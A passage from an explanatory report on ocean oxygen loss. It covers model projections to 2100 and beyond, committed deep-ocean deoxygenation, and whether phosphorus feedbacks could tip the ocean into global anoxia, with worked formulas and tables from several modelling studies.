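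Several faults in the models could explain the gap. Their grids are too coarse for the narrow currents and eddies that carry oxygen into shadow zones. Records of past winds, which drive much of the circulation, are uncertain. Until recently, global models also left out the phosphorus and iron that oxygen-poor sediments release. Li and colleagues point to gas exchange at the surface, where most models ignore the bubbles that breaking waves force into the water. In the Labrador Sea, where deep water forms, the usual formula gives only a third as much oxygen uptake as one that includes bubbles.

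The measurements may also account for part of the gap. If a natural swing in circulation lowered deep oxygen between 1960 and 2010, models would not be expected to reproduce it in those same decades. Nobody knows how much of the gap each factor explains. When judging the danger, it seems sensible to allow for future losses about twice as large as the models project.

### How much oxygen could go by 2100

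Projected oxygen loss this century depends mainly on emissions. The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean projects that the ocean will lose a further 3.2 to 3.7 per cent of its oxygen by 2081–2100 if emissions stay very high, and 1.6 to 2.0 per cent if they fall quickly. Many researchers now think the very high path is unlikely because it assumes a huge growth in coal use. Including the 2 per cent already lost, the total would be between 5 and 6 per cent on the high path and about 4 per cent on the low one.

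Li and colleagues' figures for oxygen escaping into the air allow a rough check. In earlier models, the sea released about 1.7 billion tonnes a year in the recent past. By the end of the century it would release 2.8 billion tonnes a year on a middle path and 4.3 billion on the high path. If the rate rose steadily from 2000, the ocean would lose about 7 petamoles over the century on the middle path, or about 3 per cent of its oxygen, and about 9 petamoles on the high path, or about 4 per cent.

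Newer projections come from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which climate centres run the same scenarios on different models. In the models compared by Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2020), water between 100 and 600 metres deep holds less oxygen by the end of the century than in the late nineteenth century. The average drop is about 13 micromoles per kilogram under the highest-emissions scenario and about 6 under a low-emissions one. The models vary by about 5 micromoles either way under the high scenario and 3 under the low one. Many CMIP6 models publish no oxygen data. Of the 51 used in *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models* (2026), only 18 supplied it.

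Doubling the projected loss to allow for the models' bias gives a total loss of 9 or 10 per cent of the ocean's oxygen by 2100 on the high-emissions path. No projection for 2100 shows anoxia across a whole ocean basin.

The growth of low-oxygen water is harder to predict. *Paleoceanographic Insights on Recent Oxygen Minimum Zone Expansion* (2015) repeats an estimate that the volume of hypoxic water will increase by half, but models from that period gave conflicting results on whether the tropical zones would grow or shrink. Researchers reduced the disagreement by sorting water by its oxygen content instead of its location. Most CMIP6 models then show the outer, moderately low-oxygen water expanding and the nearly anoxic core shrinking, while the trend for the hypoxic water in between remains uncertain. Scientific Frontline (2023) reports that a Princeton University team doing this kind of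 work expects the oxygen minimum zone of the tropical Pacific to grow by 6 to 8 million cubic kilometres, or about 0.5 per cent of the ocean's volume, if emissions stay high.

Global Seafood Alliance's *Ocean's middle depths, home to many commercially fished species, started losing oxygen* summarises a study in which the middle depths crossed a critical threshold of oxygen loss in 2021, and more than 72 per cent of the ocean would cross it before 2080 if emissions stay high. The threshold is the point at which the loss exceeds natural variation. Crossing it shows that the change is real and unusual, but not whether animals can survive it.

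### Why some tropical waters may gain oxygen

Most climate models project that oxygen will rise in the tropical shadow zones while the ocean as a whole loses it. Taylor, Takano and colleagues (2025), in *Forcings and Mechanisms of Future Pacific Basin Oxygen Change*, note that models consistently project younger water in the oxygen minimum zones of the tropical Pacific, meaning water that has been at the surface more recently. This is surprising because warming should strengthen stratification there and keep the water below the surface for longer.

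Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Global Biogeochemical Cycles*, propose that changes in the oceans at higher latitudes, thousands of kilometres away, raise oxygen below the surface of the tropical ocean, as Francis (2026) reports in *The Global Ocean Is Deoxygenating*. A preprint, *Extratropical forcing of low-latitude subsurface oxygenation under future warming*, describes the same mechanism. Warming and extra fresh water at higher latitudes reduce the sinking of surface water in the subtropics, which by itself would lower oxygen below. But they also change the overturning between the hemispheres, which pushes the density layers of the tropical ocean down. Younger, oxygen-rich water that used to lie near the surface then lies between about 100 and 500 metres, so oxygen at those depths rises even though the sinking that normally renews it has weakened.

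The rise does not last. According to the preprint, it can ease oxygen loss in tropical waters for a century or so before the effect weakens. This timing fits another simulation, in *Loss of fixed nitrogen causes net oxygen gain in a warmer future ocean* (Oschlies, Koeve and colleagues, 2019), where the volume of water with almost no oxygen starts to grow after the middle of the twenty-second century and nearly triples within a few centuries.

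Measurements give only mixed support to the models' results for the tropics. Most models show little change or a slight gain in oxygen in the tropical thermocline, but the volume of oxygen-poor water there has increased significantly over the past fifty years. Ishizu and Ogata, however, cite ship surveys along two lines in the western Pacific that found oxygen rising in the tropical minimum layer between 1987 and 2011. The models may be wrong about these waters, or the effect they predict may not yet be strong enough to show through natural variation. Shadow zones have the least oxygen to lose, so anoxia would probably spread there first. If the models are right, the tropics have about a century of relief from oxygen loss. If they are wrong, projections understate the growth of the zones closest to anoxia.

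### The loss that past emissions have already caused

The deep ocean would keep losing oxygen for centuries after emissions stopped, because it would keep warming after surface temperatures levelled off and its water would keep ageing until the overturning circulation recovered.

Oschlies (2021) simulated an end to all carbon dioxide emissions at the close of 2020. By 2650 the ocean in the model had lost 20.3 petamoles of oxygen, or 7.4 per cent of its pre-industrial total, about four times the 1.8 per cent it had lost when emissions stopped. About 80 per cent of the loss after emissions stopped occurred below 2,000 metres. Another model, with a fuller treatment of the climate, gave a similar result when carbon dioxide was doubled and then held constant. The ocean had lost 3.6 petamoles by the time of doubling and 17.5 petamoles 650 years later. The loss that past emissions will cause is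 now larger than in Oschlies's simulation, because emissions have continued since 2020.

A loss of this size would leave the ocean far from global anoxia, because it occurs mostly in water that has plenty of oxygen. The deep Pacific and Southern Ocean waters that lose the most oxygen start with more than 150 micromoles per kilogram, well above the hypoxic range. In the simulation, hypoxic water expands by 8 per cent and water with almost no oxygen by 15 per cent. The existing oxygen minimum zones change little on average once emissions end.

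Deep-sea animals could still suffer badly. Oschlies calculated a metabolic index, the ratio of the oxygen the water can supply to the oxygen a resting animal needs, and found that it falls by 10 to 25 per cent over much of the deep ocean. Animals there have adapted to very steady conditions, so a small change may matter more to them than to animals near the surface, which are used to large swings. However, researchers know the index mainly from upper-ocean species and have yet to confirm that it works for deep-sea ones.

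Some plans for slowing global warming would make the oxygen loss worse. In *Potential impacts of marine carbon dioxide removal on ocean oxygen*, Oschlies, Slomp and colleagues simulated fertilising the southern oceans with iron, and growing seaweed and then sinking it. Both methods take carbon dioxide out of the air by sending organic matter into the deep ocean, where microbes use up oxygen as they break it down. In the simulations, this removed many times more oxygen than the reduced warming saved. Harvesting the seaweed instead of sinking it led to a net gain in oxygen, because it left less matter to decay and fewer nutrients in the water.

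### What happens over thousands of years

Oschlies estimates that the loss by 2650 would be 2.5 times as large, or about 18 per cent, if emissions stayed very high until 2100 and then fell to zero by 2300. Over a longer period, estimates depend on the kind of model used.

A simulation by Shaffer and colleagues (2009) suggests that the ocean would lose 10 to 20 per cent of its oxygen over the next few thousand years and then take about 100,000 years to recover. They used a box model, which divides the ocean into a few large compartments. Box models can cover such long periods because they need little computing, but they simplify the currents. Three-dimensional models simulate the currents in more detail, and in them oxygen recovers within several hundred to a few thousand years.

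The recovery often begins abruptly near Antarctica. In Oschlies's 2021 simulation, the surface temperature stays steady after emissions stop, while warmer water from the North Atlantic spreads beneath the cold surface of the Southern Ocean. Shortly after 2650, the layers become unstable and the water overturns to great depth. Old, oxygen-poor water reaches the surface, where it takes in oxygen and releases heat and carbon dioxide, warming the surface air by 0.4°C within fifty years. A similar event occurs in several other models, but Oschlies calls it plausible and uncertain. It depends on how heat and fresh water affect the Southern Ocean, which models may not simulate realistically.

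Oschlies, Koeve and colleagues continued a high-emission simulation to the year 8000. In this scenario, people emit 5,100 billion tonnes of carbon by 2300, and the ocean warms by an average of about 3°C. At the lowest point, the ocean has lost close to a fifth of its oxygen, about twice as much as lower solubility alone would remove. Oxygen then recovers, and by 8000 the ocean holds 6 per cent more than before the industrial era.

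The final gain is 13.4 petamoles, and nearly 5 of these come from changes in solubility and respiration. Lower solubility still reduces the ocean's oxygen by 24 petamoles in the year 8000, but faster decay near the surface and a stronger overturning reduce the oxygen deficit from respiration by 29 petamoles. The other 8.8 petamoles come from denitrification, in which microbes in water with almost no oxygen respire with nitrate instead. Each mole of nitrate that they use up and that isn't replaced leaves about 1.4 moles of oxygen unused. Nitrogen-fixing plankton could restore the nitrate and cancel this gain, but in the simulation they don't keep pace with the loss for about 3,000 years. Changing how the model treats these plankton cut the gain from lost nitrate by about half.

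Although total oxygen is higher by the year 8000, water with almost no oxygen still fills a larger volume than it does today. The gains lie mostly in the deep Southern, Indian and Pacific Oceans. The table lists the change in total oxygen at each date. The figures for 2100 are the IPCC's projections plus the 2 per cent already lost.

| Date | Emissions | Change in ocean oxygen | Extent of anoxia |
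|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | As they happened | About −2% since 1960 | Small areas inside oxygen minimum zones |
| 2100 | Falling quickly | About −4% | Still confined to such areas |
| 2100 | Very high | −5 to −6%, or nearly −10% if models underestimate the loss by half | Still confined to such areas |
| 2650 | None after 2020 | −7.4% | Water with almost no oxygen grows by 15% |
| 2650 | Very high until 2100, zero by 2300 | About −18% | Low-oxygen zones far larger, but no global anoxia |
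| Next few thousand years (box model) | Heavy use of fossil fuels | −10 to −20% | No global anoxia on average, though a model with so few compartments cannot show local changes |
| 8000 | Very high until 2100, zero by 2300 | +6% | Oxygen-poor zones larger than today |

Some geological evidence suggests that a lasting warm climate does not necessarily deplete the ocean of oxygen. *Enhanced ocean oxygenation during Cenozoic warm periods* examines nitrogen isotopes from two long warm periods of the past 66 million years, when the Earth was about 6°C and 13°C warmer than today, and concludes that the ocean was better oxygenated then. Those climates lasted long enough for the ocean to adjust, so they are much stronger evidence about the eventual state of a warm ocean than about the centuries of rapid warming that precede it.

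The simulation to the year 8000 also leaves out processes that could change its outcome. Its ocean exchanges nothing with the seabed and receives no nutrients from weathering rocks, so the amount of phosphorus never changes. The model also has no hydrogen sulphide. In *Ocean circulation recovery makes global-warming induced deoxygenation a transient phenomenon*, Oschlies (2025) hypothesises that warming can deplete the deep ocean of oxygen only temporarily, unless large amounts of nutrients enter the sea while it is warm.

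## Whether phosphorus could tip the whole ocean into anoxia

Phosphorus is the most important of the nutrients that could make Oschlies's temporary oxygen loss a lasting one, because adding it can start a loop in which oxygen loss causes more oxygen loss. Many geologists think this loop helped sustain past oceanic anoxic events. If it started again, anoxia could spread much further than it would from warming alone and outlast its original cause by tens of thousands of years.

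### The loop

Phytoplankton need both nitrogen and phosphorus. Some cyanobacteria can take nitrogen from the air, but no organism can make phosphorus. *The development of deep-ocean anoxia in a comprehensive ocean phosphorus model* (Donohue, Florio and Fowler, 2023) gives this as the reason researchers believe phosphorus limits marine life over geological time. Most of the ocean's phosphorus comes from weathering, the slow chemical breakdown of rock on land, and reaches the sea in rivers. It leaves the sea when sediment buries it.

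In a loop that already operates in the Baltic, extra phosphorus feeds phytoplankton, their decay uses up oxygen, and anoxic sediment releases more phosphorus. Some of this phosphorus comes from iron minerals and some from buried organic matter, which loses phosphorus much faster than carbon under anoxic water. Watson and colleagues assume that sediment buries one atom of phosphorus for every 250 atoms of organic carbon under oxygenated water, but only one for every 4,000 under anoxic water. The phosphorus that isn't buried returns to the water and feeds more growth when currents bring it back to the light. *A New Phosphorus Paradigm for the Baltic Proper* estimates that the same seabed there releases three to five times as much phosphorus under anoxic water as under oxygenated water.

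If each round of this loop returns less phosphorus than the one before, the ocean settles at a somewhat lower oxygen level. The loop runs away only if anoxia spreads over so much sediment that burial can no longer keep up with the phosphorus coming in from rivers.

### How close the ocean is to running out of oxygen

The American oceanographer Alfred Redfield compared the ocean's supply of oxygen with the demand in 1958. Watson and colleagues repeat his calculation with newer figures. Deep water contains about 2.2 micromoles of phosphate per kilogram. If phytoplankton used all of it when the water rose to the surface, the decay of the organic matter they made would need 150 molecules of oxygen for each atom of phosphorus:

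demand = 2.2 × 150 = 330 micromoles per kilogram

Water sinking from the surface at 5°C carries about 320 micromoles of oxygen per kilogram. By this calculation, decay should use up all the oxygen in the deep sea.

Most of the deep sea has plenty of oxygen because phytoplankton leave much of the phosphate unused, especially in the Southern Ocean, where water often sinks again before they have taken up its nutrients. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the phosphate in the deep ocean arrived there in sinking organic matter. Decomposing that matter therefore uses about 100 to 130 micromoles of oxygen per kilogram of seawater, which would leave 190 to 220, close to the measured average of 170 to 200.

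Even with the corrected figures, the margin before anoxia is smaller than it seems. If phytoplankton kept using the same share of the phosphate, oxygen demand would equal supply once the ocean held about 2.4 to 3.2 times as much phosphorus as it does now. But demand would also equal supply at today's phosphorus level if phytoplankton used nearly all the phosphate.

Watson and colleagues think fire and forests help to maintain this near balance. When oxygen in the air rises, fires burn more forest, and with fewer tree roots to break up rock, less phosphorus reaches the sea. Marine life then buries less organic carbon, and oxygen in the air stops rising. This regulation takes millions of years, so it offers no protection against a disturbance that lasts thousands of years.

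### What set off the anoxic events of the past

Oceanic anoxic events left layers of black shale, a rock rich in organic carbon, often at sites far apart. The events seem to have happened only in warm periods, many of them in the age of the dinosaurs, and several coincided with enormous volcanic eruptions that covered whole regions in basalt.

The eruptions probably caused anoxia mainly by fertilising the sea. Their carbon dioxide warmed the climate, which sped up weathering through heavier rain and faster chemical reactions. Fresh basalt also weathers quickly and contains phosphorus. Kemena, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Ocean phosphorus inventory*, cite estimates that weathering increased two- to fourfold during an event a little over 90 million years ago, when the air held about 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 430 today.

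Warming alone is a weaker explanation for anoxia. Warmer water holds less oxygen, but this removes only part of the ocean's supply. Slower circulation carries less oxygen to the depths, but it also brings less phosphorus to the surface, which partly offsets the loss.

Under very high emissions, carbon dioxide could pass 1,000 parts per million early in the next century. However, the volcanoes emitted carbon dioxide for much longer than people could burn fossil fuels. Kemena and colleagues cite Kidder and Worsley, who argued in 2012 that burning all the known reserves would not cause a modern anoxic event, though it might leave large volumes of water with almost no oxygen.

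### The model of Watson, Lenton and Mills

Watson and colleagues built a deliberately simple model to find out whether people could cause such an event. It treats the ocean as a single tank of phosphorus:

change in phosphorus per year = input from rivers − burial in sediment

The model ocean starts with 3.1 × 10¹⁵ moles of phosphorus. Before industrialisation, rivers added 92 billion moles a year, or about 2.9 million tonnes, and burial removed the same amount. At that rate, an atom of phosphorus stays in the ocean for about 34,000 years on average. Ozaki, who has built a similar model, puts the average at 15,000 to 20,000 years.

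Sediment buries phosphorus in three forms. Let *p* be the amount of phosphorus in the ocean compared with the present amount, and *f* the share of the seafloor that lies under anoxic water. Burial, in billions of moles a year, is then:

- with organic matter: 5,750 × *p* × [*f* / 4,000 + (1 − *f*) / 250]
- on iron minerals: 23 × *p* × (1 − *f*)
- in calcium minerals: 46 × *p*

The number 5,750 is the organic carbon that sediment buries each year. Dividing it by 250 for oxygenated seafloor, or by 4,000 for anoxic seafloor, gives the phosphorus buried with it. Today, when *f* is almost zero, the three terms are 23, 23 and 46, for a total of 92. If the whole seafloor became anoxic, the iron term would vanish and the organic term would fall by fifteen-sixteenths, so burial would be about half as effective at removing phosphorus.

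A further formula gives the anoxic share of the seafloor:

*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (0.4*p* − *a*)))

Here 0.4*p* is the demand for oxygen and *a* is the supply, measured as the amount of oxygen in the air relative to today. Watson and colleagues hold *a* at 1 because oxygen in the air changes far more slowly than phosphorus in the sea. The 0.4 is roughly the share of phosphate that phytoplankton use. The 10 sets how abruptly the ocean switches from one state to the other.

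At today's phosphorus level, 0.4*p* − *a* is −0.6, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁶), or about 0.25 per cent, close to the 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the seafloor that lies under anoxic water today. With twice as much phosphorus, it gives 1 / (1 + e²), or 12 per cent. With 2.5 times as much, demand equals supply and the result is exactly 50 per cent. The table also shows the total burial at each level, calculated from the three terms.

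| Phosphorus in the ocean (today = 1) | Anoxic share of the seafloor | Total burial (pre-industrial = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.88 |
| 2.25 | 27% | 1.96 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 1.89 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.72 |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 2.07 |

The last column shows why there is a tipping point. The amount of phosphorus in the ocean is steady only when burial matches the input from rivers. As phosphorus builds up, burial rises to about 1.96 times its pre-industrial rate, then falls because anoxia spreads over the sediment. If rivers supply more than that peak rate, burial cannot match the input until the ocean holds nearly four times as much phosphorus as today and almost the whole seafloor is anoxic.

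To reverse the change, the phosphorus input must fall below the low point in the table, about 1.72 times the pre-industrial input. Between that point and the level that tips the ocean into anoxia, the ocean stays in whichever state it is already in, mostly oxygenated or mostly anoxic. Watson and colleagues report this range as 1.75 to 1.95 times the pre-industrial input.

People have already roughly doubled the phosphorus reaching the sea, according to Watson and colleagues, so the present input would eventually cause the shift to anoxia if it continued. However, doubling the input adds 92 billion moles a year, which amounts to only 3 per cent of the ocean's phosphorus in a thousand years. In the model, the ocean takes about 100,000 years to become fully anoxic if the input is held at 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, and much longer if it is held at twice the pre-industrial level.

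### Mining, weathering and the worst case

Faster change needs a much larger input. Watson and colleagues simulated releasing all the phosphorus in the world's known phosphate rock, including deposits not yet profitable to mine, over a thousand years. They put this at about 2 × 10¹⁵ moles, roughly two-thirds of what the ocean holds now. The anoxic share of the seafloor rose from 0.25 to 2.7 per cent, and to about 20 per cent when they doubled the release. The effect was minor when only a tenth of the mined phosphorus reached the sea. By the formula, a tenth of the smaller release would raise the anoxic share to about 0.3 per cent.

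They then added warming, which they assumed would double weathering for 50,000 years. In the worst case, which combined this with twice the known phosphate rock, the ocean entered a full anoxic event within 2,000 years and did not recover for nearly 100,000 years.

Neither phosphorus mining nor doubled weathering is enough by itself to do this so quickly. Mining raises the ocean's phosphorus to about 2.2 times the present level within a thousand years, but when it ends, burial exceeds the normal input from rivers and the phosphorus slowly declines. With doubled weathering, the input stays slightly above the most that burial can remove, so phosphorus remains high for as long as the extra weathering lasts. By a rough calculation from the published equations, a quarter to a third of the seafloor would be anoxic for most of that time. This would be an anoxic event in the geological sense, in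 which anoxia covers large basins, but parts of the ocean would still have oxygen.

The worst case requires mined phosphorus to reach the sea at about 120 million tonnes a year for a thousand years, more than 40 times the pre-industrial input from rivers. Watson and colleagues call the mining scenarios an upper bound and cite a projection that the total reaching the sea may be ten times smaller.

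The model also depends on the formula for *f*. Watson and colleagues chose its constants to match today's anoxic area and the behaviour of other models, rather than deriving it from measurements of how the ocean responds to phosphorus. *Atmospheric Oxygen Abundance, Marine Nutrient Availability, and Organic Carbon Fluxes* (Cole, Ozaki and Reinhard, 2022) lends some support to the formula's midpoint. In its simulations, the deep ocean stays largely without oxygen until the air contains about 40 per cent as much oxygen as today, which is where the formula puts the midpoint at present phosphorus levels. But this result concerns the supply of oxygen, and doesn't show that phytoplankton would use the same share of the phosphate if there were 2.5 times as much of it.

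### Evidence that the loop once ran

The best recent evidence for a runaway loop comes from an event in the Cambrian period, nearly 500 million years ago. Geologists call it SPICE (Steptoean Positive Carbon Isotope Excursion), after a worldwide shift in the carbon isotopes of marine rocks. Sørensen and Dahl studied it in *Cascading oxygen loss shorewards in the oceans* (*One Earth*, 2024). They analysed drill cores from the Alum Shale, a black shale in Scandinavia, and fitted a model of the carbon and molybdenum cycles to the results, according to the University of Copenhagen's Globe Institute (*Researchers document a tipping point for marine anoxia*, 2024).

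The molybdenum in shale indicates how much of the seafloor was euxinic when the shale formed. Molybdenum stays dissolved in oxygenated water but sinks into the sediment where hydrogen sulphide is present. As euxinic water spreads, the ocean loses molybdenum, and new shale contains less of it. Sørensen and Dahl found that the molybdenum cycle changed too fast for extra nutrients from land to explain it alone. Their model matched the speed only if anoxic sediment also released phosphorus. They infer that anoxia spread from deeper water towards the shore until it reached sediment rich enough in phosphorus to keep the process going.

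ECO Magazine's *Scientists Document Self-Propelling Oxygen Decline in the Oceans* quotes Dahl as saying that this "self-amplifying loop led to a rapid and prolonged marine anoxia". The evidence for a loop is indirect because it rests on ruling out a slower explanation within one model, but it comes from a real ocean rather than from assumptions about how oceans behave.

The Cambrian example is much less useful for judging how near today's ocean is to the same threshold, partly because the Cambrian air probably held less oxygen. Lenton, Dahl and other researchers argued in 2016 that early land plants raised oxygen to modern levels, and those plants spread after the Cambrian. If the air had held half as much oxygen as today, the formula of Watson and colleagues would put 27 per cent of the seafloor under anoxic water even with today's phosphorus, and such an ocean would need only a small further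 change to cross the threshold. The Cambrian ocean also had wide, shallow shelves, because high sea levels had flooded the edges of the continents.

### What three-dimensional models find

No three-dimensional model that has tested the loop under a high-emissions future has produced a wholly anoxic ocean. In an early example, Palastanga and colleagues (2011) doubled the dissolved phosphorus that rivers deliver. Over 10,000 to 100,000 years, sediment released more phosphorus and low-oxygen water spread, but the ocean did not tip into anoxia. Watson and colleagues reply that these runs added far less phosphorus than their mining scenarios.

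Niemeyer, Kemena and colleagues ran a stronger test in *A model study of warming-induced phosphorus–oxygen feedbacks* (2017). They simulated very high emissions, which warmed the air by almost 10°C, and ran the model once with the ocean's phosphorus fixed and once with weathering and sediment free to change it. By 3005 in the second run, weathering had more than doubled and the ocean's phosphorus had risen by 27 per cent. The volume of water with almost no oxygen was four to five times as large as in the run with fixed phosphorus. The seafloor beneath such water had grown 19-fold, to about 7 million square kilometres, or 2 per cent of the ocean floor. The journal has since attached a correction to the paper, so its exact figures need some caution.

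The formula of Watson and colleagues gives only 0.7 per cent for the same increase in phosphorus, probably in part because it leaves out the direct effects of warming. It therefore predicts less anoxia than the simulation by Niemeyer and colleagues over the next thousand years, but more later on. When Niemeyer and colleagues continued their simulation to the year 10,000, the ocean's phosphorus more than tripled. At that level, the formula makes nearly 90 per cent of the seafloor anoxic. In the simulation, however, the ocean's average oxygen content reached its minimum in the year 3415, at about two-thirds of the pre-industrial amount, and then rose.

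Kemena and colleagues explain much of the difference. They ran the same model in 12 versions to the year 5000, changing the assumptions about weathering, sediment and the shape of the seabed. In most of the runs with added phosphorus, growth increased at first. But as oxygen fell, denitrification removed nitrate faster than nitrogen-fixing plankton could replace it, as in the simulation to the year 8000. These plankton grow poorly in cold water and where iron is scarce. Phytoplankton were then short of nitrogen, so much of the extra phosphorus sank again unused. In the run with a typical rate of weathering, almost all of the phosphorus added around the year 5000 went unused. The 0.4 in the formula of Watson and colleagues therefore falls as phosphorus rises instead of staying constant, and the demand for oxygen rises much more slowly than the formula assumes.

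This brake may not hold for as long as an anoxic event lasts. Sediments from two events in the age of the dinosaurs contain signs of abundant nitrogen-fixing bacteria, which suggests that these bacteria eventually made up the nitrogen shortage. Kemena and colleagues also set the iron supply in advance, although low-oxygen sediment releases iron as well as phosphorus, which would help the bacteria. The brake is therefore good evidence against a runaway in the next few thousand years, but weaker evidence about the next hundred thousand.

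The sediment may also run out of phosphorus to release. Many models assume an unlimited supply from the seabed. Kemena and colleagues limited the supply to what the top 10 centimetres of mud contain, about 35 grams per square metre, and found that sediment under low-oxygen water was depleted within years to decades. In their model, the rise in ocean phosphorus caused by sediment was a sixth of what it was with an unlimited supply. On their best estimates, the ocean's phosphorus increases by 30 per cent by the year 5000, with 25 points coming from weathering, 3 from sediment and 2 from fertiliser, sewage and soil erosion. The increase ranges from 2 to 60 per cent across versions of the model, mostly because the natural rate of weathering is poorly known, with estimates differing sixfold.

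A review of ocean tipping points, *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points*, lists the work of Kemena and colleagues among models that tip into widespread deoxygenation over centuries to millennia. That description fits the study poorly. In its simulations, the volume of water with almost no oxygen increased at most fivefold compared with a run without extra phosphorus, and Kemena and colleagues concluded that nitrogen eventually limits the feedback loop.

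### Why the shelves matter

The strongest reason to distrust the reassuring results is that coarse models represent continental shelves badly. Shelves, the shallow margins of the continents, and the slopes beyond them bury most of the ocean's phosphorus (88 per cent in the simulation by Niemeyer and colleagues). This burial is the main way phosphorus leaves the ocean, and it continues as long as the water above contains oxygen. If low-oxygen water spread over these areas, burial would fall sharply, and the response could be much more abrupt than the smooth curve in the formula of Watson and colleagues. Ozaki (2024), in *The tipping point for pervasive ocean anoxia*, reaches a similar view from experiments with his own model, in which coastal anoxia could dramatically change the ocean's total oxygen.

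Niemeyer and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving each coarse grid cell a detailed map of the seabed beneath it. The share of the continental margins covered by water with almost no oxygen rose from 0.12 per cent at the start to 5.6 per cent in 3005, which was too little for widespread coastal anoxia. They assumed an unlimited supply of phosphorus in shelf sediment, so if anything they overstated the effect. But the detailed map affected only the exchange with the sediment. The currents remained coarse, so the model could not simulate how low-oxygen water moves up a slope and onto a shelf.

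Some physical differences make anoxia less likely in the modern ocean. Shelves now cover about 26 million square kilometres, compared with 46 million late in the age of the dinosaurs, when seas were higher. Wind and winter cooling also mix most shelf water every year. The known dead zones cover about 1 per cent of the shelf area, and most are hypoxic rather than anoxic. Rising seas will enlarge the shelves, and larger shelves bury more phosphorus while they have oxygen but release more if they lose it.

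The Baltic gives some reason to doubt that sediment runs out of phosphorus quickly. Its anoxic seabed has been a source of phosphorus for decades, though *A New Phosphorus Paradigm for the Baltic Proper* offers only tentative explanations for this.

### Present flows and the thresholds

The planetary boundaries framework, a set of proposed limits on human pressure on the Earth, includes a limit on the flow of phosphorus into the ocean. Rockström and colleagues introduced this limit in 2009 to reduce the risk of a large anoxic event. They set it at 11 million tonnes a year, about ten times their estimate of the natural rate, and suggested that exceeding it would make such an event more likely within a thousand years. The framework's 2023 update puts the actual flow at about 22.6 million tonnes a year, about twice the limit.

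Comparing these numbers with the model's threshold takes some care. Most phosphorus in rivers is locked in mineral grains, and phytoplankton can use only part of it. Watson and colleagues count only the usable part, while the boundary covers the whole flow.

| Phosphorus reaching the sea | Million tonnes a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial input in the model of Watson and colleagues | 2.9 | Usable phosphorus |
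| The model's tipping point, if the input never falls | 5.6 | Usable phosphorus |
| Natural and modern input in estimates cited by Niemeyer and colleagues | About 4 and 11 | Usable phosphorus |
| Planetary boundary | 11 | All phosphorus |
| Present flow in the 2023 update | 22.6 | All phosphorus |
| Mining scenario, all known rock | About 60 | Usable phosphorus, for 1,000 years |
| Mining scenario, twice the known rock | About 120 | Usable phosphorus, for 1,000 years |

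The modern input is above the model's tipping point on either way of counting. But the tipping point describes the ocean's eventual state, not how long it would take to get there. If phytoplankton could use all 22.6 million tonnes, the flow continued for a thousand years and sediment buried none of the extra, the ocean's phosphorus would rise by about 20 per cent. The formula would then put the anoxic share of the seafloor at 0.55 per cent instead of 0.25. The boundary is therefore a sensible warning about the direction of change, but it is a better guide to lakes and coasts, which respond within years, than to when a global event would happen.

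### Whether there is enough phosphate rock

Phosphate rock is mostly the remains of ancient marine sediment, and nearly all that is mined becomes fertiliser. Watson and colleagues used the United States Geological Survey's estimate for 2016 of 69 billion tonnes of reserves, the rock that companies could mine profitably today. The Survey's recent estimates are a little over 70 billion tonnes, most of it in Morocco and Western Sahara. Resources, which include deposits that may become worth mining later, exceed 300 billion tonnes. Some researchers think the reserve estimate is too high because it includes deposits that nobody has properly surveyed.

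Watson and colleagues assume that the rock is about 20 per cent phosphorus by weight, which must be too high. Pure fluorapatite, the main phosphate mineral, is only about 18 per cent phosphorus, and commercial rock is usually nearer 13. At 13 per cent, the reserves contain enough phosphorus to raise the ocean's total by about 9 per cent, instead of the 15 per cent they calculate, and the known resources enough to raise it by about 40 per cent instead of 65. The worst case would then need more than 900 billion tonnes of rock, three times the known resources. Companies now mine about 240 million tonnes a year, so they would have to mine almost four times as much every year for a thousand years.

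Mined phosphorus could not sustain the present input for long enough either. Even on the more generous figure, the known resources would keep rivers carrying phosphorus at twice the natural rate for about 22,000 years, if all of it reached the sea. In the model, the ocean tips into anoxia only after well over 100,000 years at that rate.

Much of the phosphorus would never reach the ocean, or would take a very long time to get there. Crops take up some of it, soil binds some, and river and lake beds hold more. The mining scenarios depend heavily on whether this phosphorus is permanently lost or only delayed. Watson and colleagues assume in their upper bound that the land eventually releases all of it, which might be true over tens of thousands of years. In that case, the release would take much longer than the mining, and burial in the seabed would have more time to remove the phosphorus.

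### Whether the inputs would last

Farmers have good reasons to use less phosphate rock: it costs money, a few countries hold most of the supply, and phosphorus that washes into rivers is wasted. Kemena and colleagues use a projection in which the human contribution of phosphorus falls after 2100 as the easily mined deposits run out. People would also notice the damage to coasts and lakes thousands of years before the deep ocean changed. Watson and colleagues hope that later generations would see such sustained use as irresponsible and stop it.

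Weathering is harder to control because it depends on the climate, and warming from fossil fuels will probably remain noticeable for at least 10,000 years and perhaps 50,000. Under the rule that Niemeyer and Kemena use, 5°C of warming on land and a 50 per cent increase in plant growth would almost double weathering, to about 1.9 times its natural rate. Warming of 2.5°C and a 20 per cent increase in growth would raise it by only 35 to 40 per cent. If weathering stayed at 1.4 times its natural rate permanently, the model of Watson and colleagues would settle with anoxic water over about 1.3 per cent of the seafloor, five times as much as today but far short of the tipping point.

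Faster weathering also removes carbon dioxide from the air, which gradually cools the climate and slows the weathering again. This effect was small over the first thousand years in the runs by Niemeyer and colleagues, but it continues for as long as the extra weathering does. An anoxic event caused by people would therefore need very high emissions, weathering that stays about twice as fast for tens of thousands of years, and a nitrogen shortage that ends in time for phytoplankton to use the phosphorus. A large release of mined phosphorus would bring on anoxia sooner. Without it, the ocean would take many thousands of years to become anoxic in any of these models, and during that time people could remove carbon dioxide from the air or keep phosphorus on the land.

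## What low-oxygen oceans did to life in the past

Animals can suffocate long before the sea becomes anoxic. In the best available simulation of the largest extinction in the fossil record, about 252 million years ago, more than half of the seafloor still had oxygen. But the water had become much hotter, so animals needed more oxygen.

### Why warm water makes low oxygen deadlier

Nearly all sea animals apart from mammals and birds are about as warm as the water around them. As the water warms, their metabolism speeds up and their demand for oxygen rises exponentially. *Phanerozoic co-evolution of O2-CO2 and ocean habitability* points out that animals in a warm ocean may therefore run short of oxygen before hypoxia shows up in the rock record.

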